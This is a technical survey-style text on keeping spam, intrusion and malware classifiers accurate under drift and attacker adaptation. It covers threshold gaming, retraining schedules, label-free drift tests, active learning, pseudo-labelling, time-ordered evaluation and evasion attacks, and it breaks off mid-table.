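A model that keeps correcting itself can hide changes in its inputs. Many drift detectors look for a rise in errors, and the updates may remove the errors before there are enough to trigger an alarm. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) found that in one such model, a collection of decision trees, small updates within existing trees caused 98.6 per cent of this loss of the error signal. Switching to a fixed model restored the signal but lowered accuracy by up to about 24 percentage points after the largest changes.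 An operator could run a fixed copy alongside the updated model and use only the copy to detect drift.

### Attacks that gather below the threshold

Attackers who know roughly where the threshold is have no reason to score much below it. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudulent orders tend to collect just under the boundary for investigation. The operator may see an unusual number of items there while counts at other scores stay steady. Lowering the threshold catches the current group, but the attackers can then lower their scores again.

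People respond to other thresholds in the same way. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a poverty index whose scores at first roughly followed a bell curve, then shifted over time to one side of the cut-off. But *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) notes that credit scores and restaurant ratings show no visible jump at important cut-offs. In a field experiment in Kenya, people who knew an app's exact decision rule still often changed their behaviour by too much or too little. A smooth distribution of scores is therefore weak evidence that nobody is gaming the filter.

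Butler and colleagues give labelled orders more weight in updates the closer they are to the boundary. This concentrates learning where attackers gather, but it also increases the effect of any wrong labels there. Alternatively, the defender can vary the threshold at random, so that attackers cannot rely on a score just below it to avoid detection. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models a defender who does this and favours higher thresholds when false alarms carry a larger penalty.

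### Thresholds that swing

An operator who resets the threshold after every incident may move it back and forth indefinitely. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple model where some people adapt perfectly to the threshold and others never adapt.

Attackers who adapt to a filter first gather just below its threshold, so the operator lowers it to catch them. The attackers then reduce their scores further, so most items just above the new threshold are legitimate, and raising it again looks better on the latest data. When the operator does so, the attackers return to their old position. In a simulation of 100,000 people, these swings were large even when only a tiny share of the people did not adapt. A stable threshold exists if people respond with some error, as they did in Kenya, but automated attacks may be more precise.

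Small samples can cause similar swings even when attackers change nothing. An operator who uses 1,600 legitimate examples to set a threshold for a 0.1 per cent false positive rate is relying on the one or two with the highest scores, which will differ between samples.

In either case, the threshold keeps moving up and down, and periods with many missed attacks alternate with periods of many complaints from blocked users. The operator can reduce the swings by using several weeks of data, limiting the size of each change and waiting for enough evidence. *IDSForge* (2026), for instance, describes an intrusion detector that updates only when confirmed false positives exceed a set rate over a sliding window, so a few false alarms do not trigger a change. But waiting delays the response, so an operator may want to act at once against a very harmful attack.

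### When no threshold helps

If attacks and legitimate items have the same scores, moving the threshold only trades missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse. To check for this, the operator can list the shares of verified attacks and legitimate items that each possible threshold would flag. If the two shares rise at the same rate, the scores do not separate these attacks from legitimate items.

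*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) gives an example with a model that detects malicious edits. When a false positive carried more than 30 times the penalty of a miss, the threshold with the lowest total penalty was 1, at which the model flagged nothing. At any lower threshold, the model would have flagged too many good edits to justify the vandalism it caught.

Repeated adjustment can leave a defender unable to catch new attacks without risking the rejection of legitimate inputs. *NetGuise* (2026) tested a system that disguises internet traffic to get past censors, so the attacker here is the person avoiding censorship. In each round, the censor's classifier learned to recognise the most obvious disguises, and the system found rarer ones. To catch those, the censor would have to tighten the classifier's boundary so much that it risked blocking ordinary traffic.

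Overlap can also appear when legitimate inputs change. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. When the harmless programs were of familiar kinds, it caught 99.92 per cent of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. But it gave a score above 0.999 to 18 per cent of harmless programs built with software tools absent from its training data. No threshold that kept the false positive rate on these programs at or below 1 per cent caught any malware. A second model, which measured each file's structure, still caught 99.2 per cent, so the files contained the information needed to separate the two classes, but MalConv's scores did not.

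## Deciding when to retrain

If no threshold separates the new attacks from legitimate items, the operator has to retrain the model. The operator can do so on a fixed schedule or when a test detects drift, a change in the data since the last training. Retraining too rarely lets attacks through, and retraining too often wastes labels, computing time and engineers' attention.

### The cost of waiting

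Suppose the invented filter ages steadily, so that with each day since its last training it misses ten more attacks a day. If a missed attack costs 50 cents, the daily loss grows by h = $5 every day. If a retraining costs c = $2,000 and the operator retrains every P days, the average cost per day is

c/P + hP/2

The daily cost is lowest, at $141, when P = √(2c/h), or about 28 days. Retraining weekly would cost $303 a day, and retraining every 90 days would cost $247 a day.

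Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, derive an upper limit on how many retrainings are worth their cost over T periods:

T − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that one more period's data can change the model's error rate. If the result is below 1, the operator should not retrain at all. Over 12 weeks, this happens when α is more than 121 times L. Regol and colleagues also point out that drift detectors ignore these costs, and so signal the need to retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

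Both calculations assume that the operator knows how quickly the model's performance declines. A new attack can suddenly make the model much worse, which is the main argument for retraining triggers.

### Schedules and triggers compared

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on a schedule, retraining when recent errors exceeded a threshold, and retraining when a detector called ADWIN found that the error rate had changed between the older and newer parts of a moving window. The data were an artificial stream, records of network intrusions and records of loan defaults, each with a change halfway through. Every active policy had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. These are the average accuracies after the change, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings:

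| Policy | Artificial data, sudden change | Artificial data, gradual change | Artificial data, repeated switching | Network intrusions, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 28.7% |
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% | 84.4% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% |

The schedule did best except when the data kept switching between two states. The triggers did better there, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The error threshold often reacted to noise. When retraining was quick, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none afterwards. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual change. It also did badly when attacks were rare. On card payments of which 3.5 per cent were fraudulent, it used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

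Schedules can also fail when retraining takes longer than the interval between scheduled starts. In Dasari's simulation, no retraining could start while another was under way. When each retraining took 520 steps and they were scheduled every 500, every second one was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings took place.

The retraining budget in Dasari's comparison was so strict that a few false alarms left the error threshold with none for the real change. But Dasari's assumption that every true label arrived immediately favoured triggers that depend on errors, which would do worse in security, where labels are usually delayed. The same assumption underlies Dasari's finding that a model updated after every item did as well without any full retraining.

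A better trigger may still beat a fixed schedule. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a policy that learns from signs of drift, recent performance and expected costs when to retrain. When labels were delayed, this policy outperformed a fixed schedule that retrained equally often.

### Drift tests that need no labels

Operators who cannot wait for labels can instead test whether a batch of inputs differs from an earlier one. This drift test applies to the whole batch, whereas a conformal score applies to a single decision.

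Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of items within each batch with the similarity of items across the two. The usual measure of similarity between items a and b is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, give the standard estimate, which in words is

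MMD² = (average k within the old batch) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 × (average k between the batches)

MMD² is 0.2 if the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and zero if all three are 0.6. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the software pools the two batches, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. If only 1 per cent of the random splits give 0.2 or more, the p-value is about 0.01, and the operator can conclude that the batches probably differ.

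Another test uses a one-class model, which learns a boundary around most of a single batch without labels. Items outside the boundary are outliers and the rest are inliers. If 5 of 50 items in the old batch are outliers, their ratio to inliers is 5/45, or 0.11. If the same model finds that 15 of the next batch's 50 items are outliers, the ratio is 15/35, or 0.43. The test reports drift if the difference, here 0.32, exceeds a chosen threshold.

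The operator can also sort items into clusters and watch how well the clusters hold together. For each item, let a be its average distance from the other items in its cluster and b its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette coefficient is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

An item with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. If its cluster spreads out until a = 4, the score falls to 0.5. The test reports drift when the average over all items changes by more than a threshold.

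The one-class and cluster tests reduce a batch to a single number, so they can miss a change that doesn't change that number. For example, 5 outliers of a new kind could replace 5 of an old kind.

### False alarms and missed attacks

None of these tests measures whether the classifier has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and tested it on the same objects from another. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) argues that tests which ignore the classifier cannot distinguish harmless drift like this from harmful drift.

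The test can also miss a rare attack, because if a share m of the traffic changes, MMD² is proportional to m². In the invented filter example, the new trick makes up 0.04 per cent of traffic. A holiday mailing that makes up 5 per cent is 125 times as common, so if its messages are equally unusual, it adds 15,625 times as much to MMD². Random error in the estimate is inversely proportional to batch size, so the test would need batches of several million items to detect the trick, even if nothing else changed.

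Experiments show that much larger changes are also hard to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10 per cent of the images in a batch, their best version of MMD detected 21 per cent of the shifts with 50 images and 44 per cent with 1,000. When they altered every image, it detected 44 per cent with 50 images and 78 per cent with 1,000.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested drift detectors on 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after adding artificial changes to some parts of the data. A standard MMD test reported drift in 98.4 per cent of the unchanged parts, perhaps because ordinary shopping data vary so much. A faster version, with a threshold set on unchanged data, gave false alarms in 3.2 per cent of those parts and detected 80.4 per cent of the strong changes. It was unreliable when the changes affected only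 0.29 to 0.57 per cent of rows, and even the rarest of these was seven times as common as the invented trick.

Attackers can also try to avoid triggering the drift test. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows that it is possible to construct data streams whose drift common detectors miss. Rabanser and colleagues say they did not design their method to withstand such attackers.

They do offer a way to check an alarm. The operator trains a second classifier to distinguish old data from new, takes the items it classifies as new with the most confidence, and has somebody label them. If the main model gets many of these wrong, the change is harmful. In their tests, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. In the invented filter's traffic, however, the items that look newest might all be holiday mailings.

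### A test on Android malware

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested all three label-free triggers on the five malware families with the most samples in KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps: Airpush, SMSreg, Malap, Boxer and Agent. After cleaning, the dataset had 23,190 apps with 470 numerical features each.

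They sorted each family's apps by date and split them into batches of 50. In each experiment, a model had to distinguish one family, which changed from batch to batch, from a second family that served as a control. Five families give 20 pairings. For each pairing, they tried a neural network, a support vector machine, a random forest and XGBoost (the last two are collections of decision trees). They compared training once on the first batch, retraining on every batch, and retraining only when a trigger detected drift.

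The neural network's average results, with a middling choice of settings for each trigger, were:

| Retraining policy | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | all |
| When cluster quality changes | 0.948 | over 58% |
| When the one-class ratio changes | 0.949 | over 65% |
| When MMD finds a difference | 0.938 | over 69% |
| Every batch | 0.967 | none |

The triggers therefore kept most of the benefit of constant retraining with less than half as many retrainings. Retraining also helped the other models. The lowest average for any model type with retraining on every batch was 0.933, and the highest without retraining was 0.842. Berruz Chungata and colleagues prefer the one-class trigger because its own model needs updating only after it detects drift. It was also by far the fastest to run.

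The design makes retraining look more effective than it would be in practice. A model retrained on a batch learned from the first 30 apps and was tested on the other 20, so it had always seen labelled apps from the same period as the test, as if the operator's reaction time were zero. A real detector trained on one batch has to judge the next. The model that was never retrained had this advantage only on the first batch, while the one retrained every time had it on every batch, so part of the gap between 0.825 and 0.967 comes from the test design.

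The choice of settings adds to this advantage. For each model, software tried up to 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best on the test apps. Berruz Chungata and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on performance, but argue that the comparison is fair because they tuned every model in the same way. However, they tuned the never-retrained model to the first test only and the constantly retrained one to every test in turn, so the comparison is not quite fair. They also chose the triggers' settings after seeing the resulting accuracy, which an operator could not do.

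Each test combined 20 new apps with the same 20 control apps, so half of every score came from repeated examples. If the network that was never retrained classified all the control apps correctly, its accuracy on the changing family was only about 65 per cent.

There is also no comparison with a less frequent schedule. The cluster trigger retrained on roughly two batches in five. Simply retraining on every second or third batch might have done as well, and Dasari's results suggest it could have done better.

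The largest limitation for an operator is that the models only separated one malware family from another, in equal numbers, and never saw a legitimate app, so the results contain no false positive rate. The drift tests were also unusually easy, since every batch consisted of 50 malicious apps from one family, whereas 50 items from the invented filter's traffic would usually contain no attacks. The study is good evidence that malware families change enough to make old models inaccurate, but weak evidence that these triggers would detect a new attack in mixed traffic.

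In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) attribute the expense of regular retraining to the labels. A retraining trigger therefore saves most if analysts wait for it before labelling a batch, and the number of retrainings avoided may not measure the main saving.

### When the data respond to the model

The drift discussed so far does not depend on the model. Attackers, however, change their data in response to the filter, so each retraining can cause the drift that makes the next one necessary. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) derives conditions under which this cycle stabilises.

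They write D(θ) for the data that arrive while a model with parameters θ is in use. Each retraining then chooses

θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it provokes gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

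ε < γ/β

The three quantities have the following meanings:

- ε is how strongly the data respond, measured as the furthest the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- γ is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. A high γ holds the model in place.
- β is how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. A high β lets new data pull the model further.

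People must react mildly enough to a change in the model that the next retraining changes it less than the last one did. Each change is at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before. If that ratio is 0.5, ten more retrainings shrink the changes to less than a thousandth of their original size. If it is 1 or more, the changes may never approach zero.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which repeated retraining never settles. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is 0.5 or more, the outcome is 0, and otherwise the outcome is 1. Retraining on the latest outcome therefore makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A spam filter trained only on the latest week could behave similarly. When it learns to block "che4p", spammers switch to "ch3ap". After the next retraining it blocks "ch3ap" but no longer blocks "che4p", so the spammers switch back.

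They also simulated a bank whose loan applicants could alter three of the ten features in its credit model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but did not settle when ε was large. A variant that made only one small adjustment per round also settled at low values of ε, even though none of the values tested met the condition under which the theorem guarantees that this variant will settle.

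An attacker can easily break the condition. Many attackers switch tricks completely as soon as the old one stops working, so a tiny change in a weight, just enough to push "che4p" over the threshold, can move a large part of the attack data at once and make ε very large. The theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, but attackers learn. If an operator brought back last year's filter, this year's spammers would probably attack it differently. In addition, the loss of a neural network generally lacks the bowl shape that γ measures.

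Attacks are a small share of traffic, which helps the operator because even a complete change in attackers' methods shifts the data as a whole only slightly. But many operators balance their training sets so that half the examples are attacks. For the invented filter, this would make the same change shift the training data 500 times as much. The operator can also raise γ by penalising large weights, which makes the model change less at each retraining but may make it fit the data less well.

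Keeping old data helps too. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. A filter is less likely to start missing last month's "che4p" emails if they are still in its training set.

The speed of retraining may also change who adapts to whom. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed that if the defender updates faster than the other side, the usual order reverses, so that the other side in effect moves first and the defender responds. In some of the settings they studied, both sides were better off this way. The result concerns people who want a favourable decision, such as loan applicants, and may not hold for attackers who do not care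 whether the filter works for anybody else.

A stable filter may still perform poorly. Stability means only that retraining would not change the filter, and attackers may have settled on a trick that its features cannot detect.

### Combining a schedule with triggers

Dasari suggests a regular schedule with extra retrainings when a trigger reports drift, but did not test it. The evidence supports a version of this in which a drift alarm leads to a check and only confirmed mistakes lead to an early retraining:

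1. Set the schedule from the rate at which the model ages and the cost of retraining. Leave more time between retrainings than it takes to train and deploy a model.
2. When a drift test reports a change, label some of the most unusual items and a few random ones. If the model handles them correctly, wait for the next scheduled retraining.
3. When labels confirm a new attack, from whatever source, estimate the harm it will do before the next scheduled retraining, or before attackers drop the trick if that is sooner. Retrain early if this exceeds the cost of a retraining.
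4. Limit the number of early retrainings in a month, so that noise, or an attacker who sends strange inputs on purpose, cannot use up the budget. Allow exceptions for very harmful attacks.
5. Keep to the schedule when the tests report nothing, since they can miss both gradual changes and rare attacks.

In the invented example, 400 missed attacks a day at 50 cents each cost $200 a day, and each retraining costs $2,000. The operator should therefore retrain at once if the next scheduled retraining is more than ten days away and the attackers are likely to keep using the trick for at least that long.

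## Labelling new data and retraining the model

A retraining round turns recent traffic into a new model. It has seven steps:

1. Collect the items that have arrived since the last round, with their dates and the filter's decisions, and remove duplicates.
2. Choose which items to label, since analysts have time for only a few.
3. Label them, and record when each label was given and by whom.
4. Combine them with older training data.
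5. Train the new model, either from scratch or starting from the old one.
6. Test it on items more recent than anything in its training data, and on old attacks that may return.
7. Release it with a newly calibrated threshold, and keep the old model in case the new one does worse.

Some of the collected items may be examples that attackers planted, which calls for separate checks.

### Choosing what to label

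A team that labels 80 items a day has 560 labels for a weekly round of retraining. If the team chose the items at random, it would find very few missed attacks, as with audits.

Active learning means choosing the items whose labels should improve the model most. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, picks the items the model is least sure about. If f(x) is the model's probability that item x is an attack, its margin is

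|2f(x) − 1|

An item with a probability of 0.55 has a margin of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a margin of 0.9. Analysts label the items with the smallest margins. Other versions use the model's confidence or the entropy of its prediction, but with only two classes all three measures rank items in the same order.

Alam and colleagues compared labelling 50 randomly chosen Android apps a month with labelling 50 the model was uncertain about. On apps from 2019 to 2021, random selection gave an F1 score of 62.5 out of 100, and selection by uncertainty gave 81.3. On APIGraph, a collection of apps from 2012 to 2018, the scores were 79.2 and 88.7.

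Uncertainty sampling cannot find attacks that the model confidently passes, such as "che4p p1lls", which scores 0 in the three-word filter. It may also use all the available labels on near-copies of one item the model is unsure about. Minnei and colleagues found that it can do worse than random choice when labels are scarce. They tested seven ways of choosing labels, including random choice, on EMBER, a collection of 1.5 million Windows programs. When analysts labelled 1 per cent of each month's programs, uncertainty sampling scored between 67.6 and 69.0, and random choice scored 76.7. At 10 per cent, uncertainty sampling scored about 90 and random choice scored 86.5.

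BADGE, the best method overall, selects items for variety as well as uncertainty. For each item, it calculates how training on that item would change the model's weights if the model's own answer were the true label. This is the online spam filter's update, (y − p) × x, with the model's guess in place of y. The less confident the answer, the larger the change. BADGE then picks items whose changes differ from one another. It scored 78.3 on EMBER with 1 per cent of the labels and 90.3 with 10 per cent.

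Variety alone is not enough for choosing which samples to label. A method that picked the items furthest from everything already chosen scored 64.8 on EMBER at the two smallest budgets, below the 66.3 of a model that was never retrained. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for updating malware detectors with few labels, offers a possible explanation. Most of the samples furthest from the labelled ones were harmless, and choosing them biased the detector towards harmless programs. Labelling the samples closest to known examples, half of them near malware and half near harmless programs, worked better.

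*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025), another such system, adds together scores for a small margin, low confidence and distance from the nearest labelled sample. With two classes, margin and confidence carry the same information, so the sum in effect counts uncertainty twice and novelty once.

Whatever the method, the items chosen for labelling are not typical of the traffic, so the operator still needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy or set a threshold.

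### Pseudo-labels

Analysts leave most of each batch unlabelled. The model can give these items its own labels, called pseudo-labels, usually when its confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. Each pseudo-labelled item is then added to the training set as if a person had labelled it.

Retraining can reinforce a model's own mistakes, a danger researchers call self-poisoning. Suppose the three-word filter passes many emails saying "che4p pills", and the operator adds them to the training set as legitimate. Retraining lowers the weight of "pills" from 1.5 to, say, 0.8. An email saying "cheap pills", which the filter used to catch, now scores 2.8, passes, and enters the next training set as legitimate.

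Minnei and colleagues found that retraining on pseudo-labels alone was worse than not retraining. On EMBER, a model that was never retrained scored 66.3. Pseudo-labelling the most confident 20 per cent of each batch lowered the score to 60.9, and pseudo-labelling 80 per cent lowered it to 56.1.

Alam and colleagues had more success with their own method, ADAPT, which uses a different confidence threshold for each class. Malware authors try to make their programs look harmless, but honest developers have no reason to make theirs look malicious, so ADAPT requires more confidence to label an app harmless. On APIGraph, the starting thresholds are 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless apps and 0.63 to 0.70 for malicious ones, and the method adjusts them each month. ADAPT also trains the model on blends of two samples with blended labels, which makes it less overconfident.

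Without any new human labels, ADAPT raised the F1 of XGBoost, a collection of decision trees, from 44.9 to 57.1 on the Android apps from 2019 to 2021. It raised the F1 of a neural network on APIGraph from 57.0 to 76.8. The results on Windows programs agree better with those of Minnei and colleagues. On a version of EMBER, ADAPT barely changed the F1 of a random forest, from 86.3 to 86.2, and raised that of XGBoost by 1.2 points.

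The theory behind ADAPT assumes that the data change gradually, so that the old model still classifies most new items correctly. A new attack that the model confidently classifies as harmless breaks this assumption, and only a label from a source other than the model can correct the mistake.

Pseudo-labels can, however, teach a model new signs of an attack it already recognises. *CITADEL* flips about 1 per cent of each sample's features and records the model's prediction, then flips about 5 per cent and trains the model to make the same prediction. For example, spammers might start adding "rx" to emails that say "cheap pills", which the filter already flags. If the larger change removes "cheap" and "pills", the filter can only make the same prediction by learning that "rx" is a sign of spam.

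Pseudo-labels work best when added after human labels. Minnei and colleagues first retrain the model on the analysts' labels, then add the labels that the improved model assigns with high confidence and retrain again. This helped mainly when analysts labelled less than 2 per cent of a batch. In Alam and colleagues' tests with 50 human labels a month, pseudo-labels added only 0.4 and 0.7 points to F1. On APIGraph they also raised the false positive rate from 0.36 to 0.79 per cent, which would mean about 4,300 more false positives a day at the invented filter's volume.

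### Old models and old data

Training from scratch, or cold start, discards the old model and fits a new one to all the data the operator has kept. Warm start continues training from the old model's weights. It is usually faster, but the new model may keep some of the old one's errors. Haque and colleagues chose warm start because they consider it more stable. The choice also depends on the algorithm. Alam and colleagues rebuilt their decision trees every month but used warm start for their neural networks.

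The operator also has to decide how much old data to keep. Keeping everything makes each round of retraining slower, and the old examples can outweigh the new ones. Alam and colleagues started with 23,636 labelled apps, so a month's 50 labels added only 0.2 per cent. A sliding window, which drops the oldest data as new data arrive, limits the size of the training set, but the model may stop detecting attacks that later return, as happened with the filter that kept switching between "che4p" and "ch3ap".

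Alam and colleagues checked for forgetting by testing their final models on the first year of test data. On the apps from 2019 to 2021, the final models did worse than the models in use at the time. On APIGraph, the final neural network did better than earlier versions, so forgetting does not always occur.

Retraining on pseudo-labels alone, without the original training data, lowered F1 on APIGraph by about 4 points in the first 18 months. Over a longer period, average F1 fell to 61.2, below the 66.5 of a model that was never retrained.

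A replay buffer is a compromise between keeping all old data and discarding it. *SEED* stores labelled samples from every month and mixes some of them into each training batch, controlling the balance between harmless programs and malware. It also restricts each weight update so that it interferes as little as possible with what the model learned from earlier malware. Since early labels are often wrong, Amalapuram and colleagues propose waiting 1, 3 or 11 months before adding new samples to the buffer, so that a wrong label affects one round of training instead of being replayed in all later rounds.

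An operator who keeps old attacks should also keep legitimate items from the same period. Otherwise the model may learn to classify items as attacks based on signs of age, such as an outdated software version.

### Testing in time order

Researchers often test a classifier on a randomly chosen part of their data. For malware, this lets the model train on samples that are newer than those it is tested on. Suppose a new malware family appears in June and the collection contains ten samples of it. If 80 per cent of the data go into training, a model tested on one of the ten will almost certainly have trained on some of the others. In real use, it would have had to classify the first sample without having trained on any from that family.

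Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, call this temporal bias. They argue that it inflated many published results, including some F1 scores as high as 0.99, as did spatial bias, which is an unrealistic share of malware in the data. They built a tool that enforces realistic conditions and used it to test three Android malware classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

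Time-ordered tests give much lower scores. Alam and colleagues trained three kinds of model on Android apps from 2019 and tested them, without retraining, on apps from July 2020 to December 2021. Their F1 scores were between 0.33 and 0.45. The gap between these scores and 0.99 does not measure temporal bias alone, because the apps and models also differed.

The effect of spatial bias is easier to calculate. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false positives has an F1 of 0.94 if half the test items are attacks. The same detector's F1 falls to 0.90 if a tenth are attacks, and to 0.15 at the invented filter's share of one in 1,000.

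A realistic test therefore trains only on data from before the test period and uses the share of attacks that the operator expects. It also reports scores month by month, because a single average can hide a decline. A common summary of the monthly scores is the area under time (AUT):

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k+1))/2

where f(k) is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring months. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. So do three scores of 0.7, which is why Amalapuram and colleagues plot the monthly scores as well.

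Retrained models still need such a test. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform unevenly over time even when researchers retrain them. Users of TESSERACT can choose the period that matters to them, such as the next three months.

The time order of training and test data is easy to get wrong. Minnei and colleagues date their Android training apps to 2017 to 2021 and their test apps to January 2020 to June 2022. This is probably a misprint, but if the dates are right, some of the training apps come from the test period. Legitimate files are also hard to place in time because many have no reliable date. In BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs, the malware comes from about one year and the harmless programs from thirteen.

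If an operator holds back the latest week of data for testing, the new model does not learn from the latest attacks. One solution is to train a model without that week, test it on that week and, if it passes, train it again with the same settings on all the data.

### How much a few labels can achieve

Much of the recent work builds on *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023). Its neural network uses contrastive learning to give similar internal representations to samples that belong together, such as apps from one malware family, and different representations to the rest. Each month it calculates a pseudo-loss for every new app, which roughly measures how badly the app fits its predicted label. Analysts label the apps with the highest values. According to *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024), the researchers then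 add these apps to the training data, retrain the model with a warm start and test it on the next month's apps. Alam and colleagues credit this work with cutting labelling costs by up to eight times.

Later studies report these F1 scores, out of 100:

| Study and data | Labels | Never retrained | Retrained on few labels | Retrained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnei and colleagues, Android (ELSA) | 10% of each quarter's apps | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
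| Minnei and colleagues, Windows (EMBER) | 10% of each month's programs | 66.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Alam and colleagues, Android 2019–2021 | 50 a month | 44.9 | 81.7 | 68.3 |
| Alam and colleagues, APIGraph | 50 a month | 66.5 | 89.4 | 85.5 |
| Haque and colleagues, Android 2019–2021 | 50 or 400 a month | 59.4 | 72.7 or 82.7 | – |
| Haque and colleagues, APIGraph | 50 or 400 a month | 67.2 | 90.1 or 93.5 | – |
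| Haque and colleagues, LAMDA (Android 2013–2025) | 50 or 400 a month | 30.9 | 70.9 or 77.7 | – |
| Haque and colleagues, MaMaDroid (Android 2013–2025) | 50 or 400 a month | 26.2 | 30.9 or 44.9 | – |

In every row, retraining on a small share of the labels works better than leaving the model unchanged, and on EMBER 10 per cent of the labels gives almost all the benefit of labelling everything. Labelling 10 per cent can still be a lot of work. EMBER has roughly 60,000 programs a month, so analysts would have to label about 6,000, which would take 75 days at 80 a day.

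Comparisons between studies are much less reliable than comparisons within one. Minnei and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 1 per cent, while the other two studies averaged monthly F1 without fixing it. Alam and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 3,786 malicious apps in the 2019–2021 collection, compared with 10,200 in the version that Haque and colleagues used. A model can easily classify an app in the test data if it trained on a duplicate of that app.

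Tests of similar methods show that such details can change scores considerably. With 50 labels a month on the 2019–2021 apps, the contrastive method from 2023 scored 68.5 in Alam and colleagues' tests and 69.5 in Haque and colleagues'. But boosted decision trees with uncertainty sampling scored 81.3 in the first study and 58.9 in the second. Alam and colleagues tuned their trees specifically for active learning, which may explain part of the gap. Readers therefore can't tell from the table whether ADAPT or CITADEL is better.

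In the table, Alam and colleagues' model did better with 50 labels a month than with every true label, even though the full set includes those 50. The two experiments must have differed in more than the labels, perhaps in their settings, so the last column is not an upper limit on what retraining can achieve.

*CITADEL*'s large lead over earlier methods on LAMDA should be read with similar caution. With 50 labels a month, *CITADEL* scored 70.9 and the contrastive method scored 37.4. Beating the contrastive method proves little, however, because it had broken down as a detector and wrongly flagged 93.7 per cent of harmless apps. On the MaMaDroid data, *CITADEL* still missed 52.7 per cent of malware with 400 labels a month.

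Amalapuram and colleagues report *SEED*'s results on a different scale, the AUT of a measure that covers all possible thresholds, so an operator cannot read a false positive rate from them. They also assume that only 20 per cent of the initial training data have labels. With 100 new labels a month, *SEED* scored 0.810 on new malware in BODMAS, compared with 0.613 for the contrastive method under the same conditions. *SEED* also scored higher on the 2019–2021 Android apps, at 0.855 to 0.780, but the contrastive method was slightly ahead on APIGraph, at 0.948 to 0.930. Amalapuram and colleagues attribute this to APIGraph's features, which group similar functions and so make related malware look alike. The contrastive method's score on BODMAS rose to 0.795 when all the initial data had labels, so a shortage of labels at the start is as much a weakness for it as a shortage later.

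### Does keeping up with drift stop deliberate evasion?

These studies measure how well a detector identifies malware that changed over time, but none of that malware was designed to evade the detector under test. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker targets a detector that is updated for drift.

The AdvDA detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month, it was retrained on malware from March to May 2024 and on 500 newly labelled programs, using a method that makes the network represent the old and new samples similarly. It was then tested on the following month's malware, over five months.

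They used two attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the whole model and slightly changes the brightness of the image's pixels. This is a severe test, but the altered image may not correspond to a program that runs. The second attack, MalGuise, changes the program itself by rerouting function calls through added code that does not affect what the program does. The attacker sees only the detector's score and keeps the changes that lower it most.

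The pixel attack got every sample past the updated detector, while MalGuise succeeded 13 per cent of the time. MalGuise's lower success rate is due more to the detector's design than to its monthly updates. Li and colleagues think the image network largely ignores small local changes, and MalGuise succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against MalConv, which reads raw bytes.

They then tried adversarial training, in which the defender simulates attacks on the model and trains it on the results:

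| Simulated attacks used in training | Success of small pixel changes | Success of MalGuise | Loss in detection of unaltered malware | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
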